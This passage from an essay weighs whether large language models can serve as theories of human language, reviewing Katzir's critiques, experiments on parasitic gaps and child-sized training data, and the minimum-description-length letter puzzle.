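The psychologist Gary Lupyan reports more direct evidence in a commentary on their article. He and his colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the standard rules. In a later, informal experiment, GPT-5 did as well as adults at inventing sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Models that had only learned to predict text struggled with similar tasks. The ability seemed to appear after a little further training,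 even though the added data contained no judgments about grammar.

These results expose a gap in Katzir's argument. An LLM does choose its answers by probability, but the probability of the answer "yes, that is grammatical" is different from the probability of the sentence itself, so a model can assign a high probability to "yes" even when the sentence is very unlikely. Futrell and Mahowald caution that a model may use one system to answer explicit questions about grammar and another to produce ordinary text. People also use their sense of what is correct to catch their own mistakes as they speak, and Lupyan's experiments do not test for that.

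### Does more time help?

Katzir attributes an LLM's mistakes to gaps in its knowledge, and wrote in 2023 that "further time and resources are of no use to ChatGPT". His example was GPT-3.5, which he had told to think longer. But this instruction did not really give it more time, because the model did a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word piece and went straight on to another short answer.

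Reasoning models do use extra time. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through long intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI reported that it did better on mathematics problems when it spent longer on them. The network's weights stay the same while it works, so when a quick answer is wrong and a slower one is right, missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for the error. Katzir's claim is therefore too strong for current systems.

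This does not amount to the human distinction between competence and performance. Mathematics problems are a poor test of how a system understands sentences, and a model might work out a nested sentence like a puzzle, as a student might with pencil and brackets. For people, sentences quickly get harder as the number of nested clauses grows. The difficulty also varies with noise and lack of sleep, and often eases with more time. A model with the same distinction should fail on the same sentences as people when its resources are limited, and recover when it has more. Katzir sees no evidence of this pattern in LLMs.

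People and LLMs may be more alike in their agreement errors. According to one account of human reading, cue-based retrieval, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a noun with matching features, and a nearby plural can interfere. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that found close parallels in how transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, process agreement. If those parallels hold, an LLM that continues "the key to the cabinets" with "are" may be making the mistake for much the same reason a person does. It would then be too simple to call LLMs' errors competence errors, as Katzir does in his slides.

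### A middle position and two objections

Futrell and Mahowald do not accept the LLM Theory. They write that LLMs do not replace linguistic theory, which they regard as the best available description of what speakers know. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens use atomic physics to predict correctly that a person will walk to a coffee shop, but miss that the person wants coffee. Similarly, a description of every circuit in a network would miss something important if it lacked the concept of a grammatical subject. Their view of explanation is closer to Katzir's than to Piantadosi's.

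Futrell and Mahowald claim that researchers can learn about human language from LLMs, which serve as model systems, as mice do in the study of disease. Their main argument is that hard problems have few solutions. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, but vision has to satisfy many constraints at once. Artificial networks and animals distantly related to us have arrived at solutions to vision like ours. Language is also a hard problem, so they expect brains and LLMs to share some solutions.

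Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, objects that LLMs are useful tools but poor cognitive models. Sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey in different ways, sharks by detecting electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. He imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferret lungs resemble human ones, and Resnik sees no comparable evidence for LLMs. He accepts using an LLM to estimate how predictable a word is, since this requires no claim about how the LLM works inside.

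Futrell and Mahowald reply that they would still want to study the aliens, and that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark. This is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying that sharks and dolphins work alike. The dolphins could learn from a shark that catching prey does not require echolocation, but not how echolocation works. Likewise, studying an LLM could show that learning a language does not require a particular innate rule, but not how children learn language.

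Futrell and Mahowald also accuse many critics of what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the argument that LLMs cannot model language because they learn from strings of words, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings do not capture grammar. The charge fits Bolhuis and colleagues, who argue from probability, better than it fits Katzir. Futrell and Mahowald include papers that Katzir wrote with Lan and Chemla in their list of work showing that neural networks can in principle go far beyond such statistics.

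Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, argues that LLMs are compatible with generative theories as well as usage-based ones. He and his colleagues trained a network on many languages whose syllables followed a generative theory, which biased it toward languages of that kind. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It could learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with much more data.

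Futrell and Mahowald welcome this work but give more credit to usage-based theories, because ordinary LLMs succeeded without such preparation. But McCoy's experiment makes it harder to treat neural networks in themselves as a theory of language, since the same kind of network can start with very different assumptions about what is innate.

### Which theory does the model stand in for?

Ambridge has since made a more modest claim than in his 2024 paper. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, he calls LLMs an "existence proof" that a system can acquire a grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. He grants that they need implausible amounts of text and says that he would uninvent them if he could. The existence-proof claim is close to the Proxy View, because it treats the LLM as evidence for a kind of theory rather than as the theory itself.

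Katzir responds in his lecture by asking, "What target theory is it meant to support?" Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, consider using LLMs as proxies for theories that make few assumptions specific to language but differ from LLMs in important ways. An LLM might help to show whether such a theory can explain how a learner acquires a pattern from a given body of text, and whether the theory makes patterns found in real languages easier to learn than others. Either result applies to the theory only if its differences from the LLM do not matter. If the theory is left unspecified, nobody can check this, and its supporters can count every success of an LLM in their favor and blame every failure on the LLM.

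How serious this problem is depends on what the LLM is supposed to show. Suppose a linguist claims that no learner without a particular innate bias could acquire a certain rule from the language children hear. A single learner that acquired the rule would refute this, whatever theory it represents, as long as it lacked the bias and had no more evidence than a child gets. But anyone who claims that people actually learn through general statistical mechanisms has to say what those mechanisms are.

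Futrell and Mahowald suggest one candidate, a flexible learner that can represent almost any pattern but prefers simple ones. One of their examples is the MDL network that Lan, Katzir and colleagues published in 2022. This narrows the disagreement to what counts as simple, which depends on the format in which the learner represents its hypotheses. A rule about phrases is short in a format that already includes phrases, but long in one that has only word positions. Katzir thinks people are born with a format suited to language, while Futrell and Mahowald think more general biases may be enough.

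## What the tests of generalization show about AI systems

Katzir and his critics disagree about what a learner without a linguistic bias could work out from as much language as a child hears. Researchers can test this by training networks on a known amount of text and trying them on sentences that are rare in it. Katzir has also used a puzzle about letters to question whether language models generalize as a scientist would.

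### Gaps in joined clauses

Katzir's main grammatical example is a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. The phrase "the person that Mary met yesterday" has a gap after "met", where "the person" would normally go. Ross observed that when "and" joins two clauses and one has such a gap, the other needs one too. Katzir asked ChatGPT to choose between two sentences saying that a person had arrived. Both described the person as someone "that Mary met yesterday". One added "and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow", and the other "and that John will talk to Ed about his new idea tomorrow".

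The first sentence is correct, with gaps after "met" and "about". The second is incorrect because "his new idea" fills the gap after "about". ChatGPT chose the second sentence and called it clearer and more informative.

A parasitic gap is acceptable only because there is another gap elsewhere in the sentence. English speakers reject "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", which has a gap only after "talking to". They accept "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which has a second gap after "annoy" and means that I know which person John will annoy by talking to them.

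Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy had tested several networks on simpler sentences with gaps and concluded that a learner with no linguistic bias could acquire the rules from a realistic amount of text. That would undermine this argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* by testing seven models on joined clauses and parasitic gaps. A model passed an item if it gave the grammatical next word, such as "soon" after "annoy", a higher probability than the ungrammatical "you". They used thousands of items with different words so that one odd sentence could not decide the result. GPT-3 passed 41 percent of the parasitic-gap items and 72 percent of the joined-clause items. No other model passed more than 18 percent of the parasitic-gap items or 30 percent of the joined-clause items.

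Scores this far below half suggest that something besides grammar was affecting the models. "You" is a very common word, and a model might predict it after "annoy" regardless of what came earlier. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which tests whether "who" earlier in the sentence makes a gap more likely. GPT-3 and another large model, GPT-J, did well on this measure, but each had trained on the equivalent of more than 10,000 years of human language experience, assuming a child hears 30,000 words a day. A network trained on 90 million word pieces from Wikipedia, or about eight years' worth, scored 57 percent on joined clauses and 14 percent on parasitic gaps.

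The researchers added 200 simple example sentences to the Wikipedia text and retrained the network to find out whether the network or its training text was at fault. Its score on the second measure rose from 57 to 97 percent for joined clauses and from 14 to 66 percent for parasitic gaps. They tentatively concluded that the original text contained too little evidence for a learner without a suitable bias to learn these constructions.

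The improvement may overstate how much grammar the network learned. The added sentences resembled the test sentences, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass just by learning that "who" makes "soon" likely and "you" unlikely. They also trained the network only once on the enriched text. On the first measure, the parasitic-gap score rose only from 1 to 5 percent.

### Larger models and child-sized data

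Ziv and colleagues extended the test to eight models, trained on anywhere from 8.6 million word pieces to about 9 trillion, which corresponds to more than 800,000 years of listening. On both constructions, every model except Meta's LLaMA, which had the most training data, gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability in most cases.

They found the same split with another rule. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Children hear almost nothing that would teach them this difference. An earlier study found only two questions with "that" in this position in a sample of 11,308 utterances addressed to children, and neither asked about the subject.

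Although many models failed, these results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ziv and colleagues went back to comparing raw probabilities. After "Who did you say that", they compared a verb such as "loves" with a name such as "Sue", and any particular name is improbable in almost any context. The second measure from the earlier study would have corrected for this. That study is therefore stronger evidence against models trained on child-sized data, since its Wikipedia network did badly on parasitic gaps even after the correction.

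Asking a model for its judgment produces different results. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 and a large LLaMA model rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings were nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps. They matched the expected judgment on 83 percent of English joined-clause items but only 29 percent of Norwegian ones. The parasitic-gap result needs some caution because the paper labels "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" ungrammatical when describing the test, but later treats such sentences as generally acceptable.

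Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, find large prompt-based studies hard to interpret. They know of no reason to think a prompt gives access to any sense of correctness inside the model, though they accept prompts as a convenient way to illustrate a point. If they are right, Johnsen's results do not show that GPT-4 has human-like grammar, and Katzir's 2023 exchanges with ChatGPT can serve only as illustrations.

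*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test with child-sized data. Wilcox, whose earlier conclusion Katzir had disputed, is a co-author. The team trained networks on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, which is about as much as a child hears by the age of five. They also removed every sentence that directly showed the correct rule, leaving only indirect evidence. The test covered four topics, but not parasitic gaps. One topic was yes/no questions, where children learn to say "Can the boy who is singing dance?" and not "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Another was words like "herself", which must refer to someone nearby in the sentence structure.

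After training on 10 million words, transformers scored above the chance level of 50 percent on all four topics, sometimes only slightly. They scored 68 percent on restrictions on gaps, 56 percent on yes/no questions and 53 percent on words like "herself". With 100 million words, the score on words like "herself" rose to 73 percent, but yes/no questions stayed close to chance. Children go from 38 to 80 percent on yes/no questions before they turn six, and reach about 89 percent on words like "herself" by six and a half. Researchers tested the children differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but children clearly improve faster.

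Yang and colleagues also gave networks three kinds of bias, including one that steered attention toward the grammatical structure of sentences. These biases improved scores on general tests of grammar but did not consistently help with the four topics. This makes Katzir's conclusion harder to draw, because the networks seem to lack something that children have, but adding grammatical structure, at least in this form, did not supply it.

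### Piantadosi's replies and the question of scale

In his 2023 postscript, Piantadosi had answered objections of this kind by arguing that linguists cannot use a sentence a model gets wrong to choose between theories until they say which phenomena matter and test a working version of their own theory on the same sentences. This is a fair criticism of a single exchange with ChatGPT. Lan and colleagues' thousands of items are more than anecdotal evidence, but the linguists' own theory still has not been tested in the same way. Nobody in these studies trained a learner with the innate biases that Katzir proposes and showed that it acquires parasitic gaps from the same text.

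He also suggested that most of an LLM's training data probably goes toward learning meaning, and that syntax needs much less. Children also learn about meaning from the world around them, so the total amount of text would exaggerate how much more language an LLM needs than a child to learn syntax. Yang and colleagues' results partly support him, since some grammar emerges from 10 million words, but they don't show that the rest of the grammar would emerge if a model learned meaning from another source. Lan and colleagues see no reason to think that parasitic gaps depend on information from outside the text, and their network improved when they added only sentences to its training data.

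The largest models now do well. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of their test. This shows that a network that starts without built-in rules of grammar can learn to tell these sentences apart. But Katzir asks whether a network learns what a child learns from what a child hears, and LLaMA's success after the equivalent of 800,000 years does not settle that question.

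### The letter puzzle

Katzir's other test has nothing to do with English. He showed ChatGPT seven strings and asked it for more that followed the same pattern:

aabbbccddd, abbcdd, abcd, aaaabccccd, aabbccdd, aaabbbbbcccddddd, aaabcccd

Each string has some a's, some b's, as many c's as a's, and as many d's as b's, in that order (aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ). ChatGPT did not keep the numbers matched and added e's to some of its strings. When Katzir gave it the beginning "aaaaabbc", it produced "aaaaabbcddddeeeeeee" instead of the correct "aaaaabbcccccdd".

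Minimum description length (MDL) gives a precise reason to prefer the matched pattern. Suppose that writing down a count of *k* letters takes *k* bits. The first string has counts of 2, 3, 2 and 3, so recording all four takes 10 bits. A learner who knows that the counts match needs to record only the 2 and the 3, which takes 5 bits. For all seven strings, the totals are 62 bits and 31 bits. Stating the matching rule makes the hypothesis longer, so a learner using MDL will choose it if the rule takes fewer than 31 extra bits. After the first string alone, the rule would have saved only 5 bits, and a cautious learner might have kept the counts separate.

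A third hypothesis is a list of the seven strings. If each is equally likely, specifying one from the list takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and specifying seven takes about 20.

| Hypothesis | Extra bits for the hypothesis, \|H\| | Bits for the strings, \|D : H\| |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate counts | 0 | 62 |
| Matched counts | Cost of the matching rule | 31 |
| List of the seven strings | 62, to write the counts into the list | About 20 |

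A learner that minimized only the value in the last column would choose the list, which predicts no new strings. Counting the length of the hypothesis as well prevents this. Katzir thinks LLMs make poor scientists because their training minimizes only |D : H|.

However, the explanation does not fit ChatGPT's mistake very well. ChatGPT allowed too many strings instead of memorizing the list. Both the added e's and the unmatched counts would lengthen the encoding of the seven examples, so a learner that minimized |D : H| alone would have avoided them. ChatGPT was also given these strings in a prompt, after its training. Katzir would need a further argument to show that what the training minimized determines how the finished model reasons about a new puzzle.

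His case is stronger for the small MDL networks that he, Lan and others trained directly on such patterns in 2022. Networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, could not match the MDL networks' perfect solutions. In his lecture, Katzir cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that networks generalize better when simplicity is part of the training goal. The 2025 paper, by Matan Abudy and colleagues, treats MDL as a form of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. These experiments show that the training goal can matter a great deal for small artificial patterns, but they don't show that an LLM needs MDL to learn them.

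Futrell and Mahowald support the claim that large networks already favor simple hypotheses by citing a finding called "double descent." As researchers make a network larger, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, but once the network is large enough to memorize all its training data, making it larger still can bring the errors down again. This second drop surprised many researchers, because statisticians used to expect that a model with too many parameters would memorize its training data and do badly on anything new. Futrell and Mahowald attribute double descent to a preference for simple solutions that seems to come from the training process itself.

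The two sides may mean different things by simplicity. Networks seem to favor functions that are close to linear, or simple in some similar way, whereas minimum description length (MDL) favors hypotheses that are short to write down. "The counts match" is a short rule, but a network has to count exactly to get it right for strings of any length, and exact counting may not be simple in the first sense.

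### "Automated scientists"

Katzir used the puzzle to answer Piantadosi's comparison of LLMs to automated scientists, which Katzir said should be "treated with suspicion". He accepted that scientist-like models might exist one day, but expected them to be very different from the LLMs of 2023.

Katzir's doubt rests largely on how LLMs are trained. He wrote that backpropagation keeps a network from generalizing or reasoning about its input in anything like the way people do. Newer models can reason at length before answering, use tools and have a program check their work, but they are still neural networks that learn through backpropagation. One of them, GPT-5.4, does well on the grammar test that Yang and colleagues designed, so the training method is a poor guide to what an LLM can do. According to Johnsen, inferring a model's abilities from its training is risky because the training goal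 determines how the model learns but not which structures it can use afterwards. For instance, a model can write down several possible rules, test each one and discard those that fail, although nobody trained it with MDL.

Researchers can judge an LLM's scientific work by its results, without settling how the model learns. Good results do not show that the model learns as people do. It could make a discovery that no person had made and still need thousands of times more text than a child to learn the rules for gaps. Katzir's claim about human-like learning is therefore independent of his doubts about automated scientists.

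### Lessons for testing AI systems

Judging how a model generalizes requires knowing what it was trained on. Ziv and colleagues note that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle questions like "Who did you say that loves Sue?", but they cannot tell why. The training text may have included linguistics papers that discuss this rule, or people may have corrected the model later. Smaller models trained on controlled text are less capable, but their results are easier to interpret.

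Results also depend on the choice of test items. The same network can appear ignorant or competent depending on whether the researcher corrects for common words, and an English-only test would have missed GPT-4's drop from 83 percent in English to 29 percent in Norwegian.

A failure on one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly if people would struggle too. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a study that asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean either a group of aliens or the action of pleasing. They write that they, as professional linguists, were not sure of the answer. Lupyan (2025) writes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that progress may require giving up some long-held ideas about evaluating knowledge of language. One such idea is that a high score means the same thing for a model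 as for a person. A child who passes a test of parasitic gaps has learned the rule from a few years of speech, but a model may have needed millennia's worth of text.

Katzir's worry about the role of LLMs in society also applies outside tests. If a model outputs only what is probable, its users need another way to find out what is correct. In mathematics, they can have the model write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and confirm that the proof is correct however the model arrived at it. No comparable program can check moral advice or the merits of a poem, so people have to judge for themselves whether a plausible answer is also a good one.
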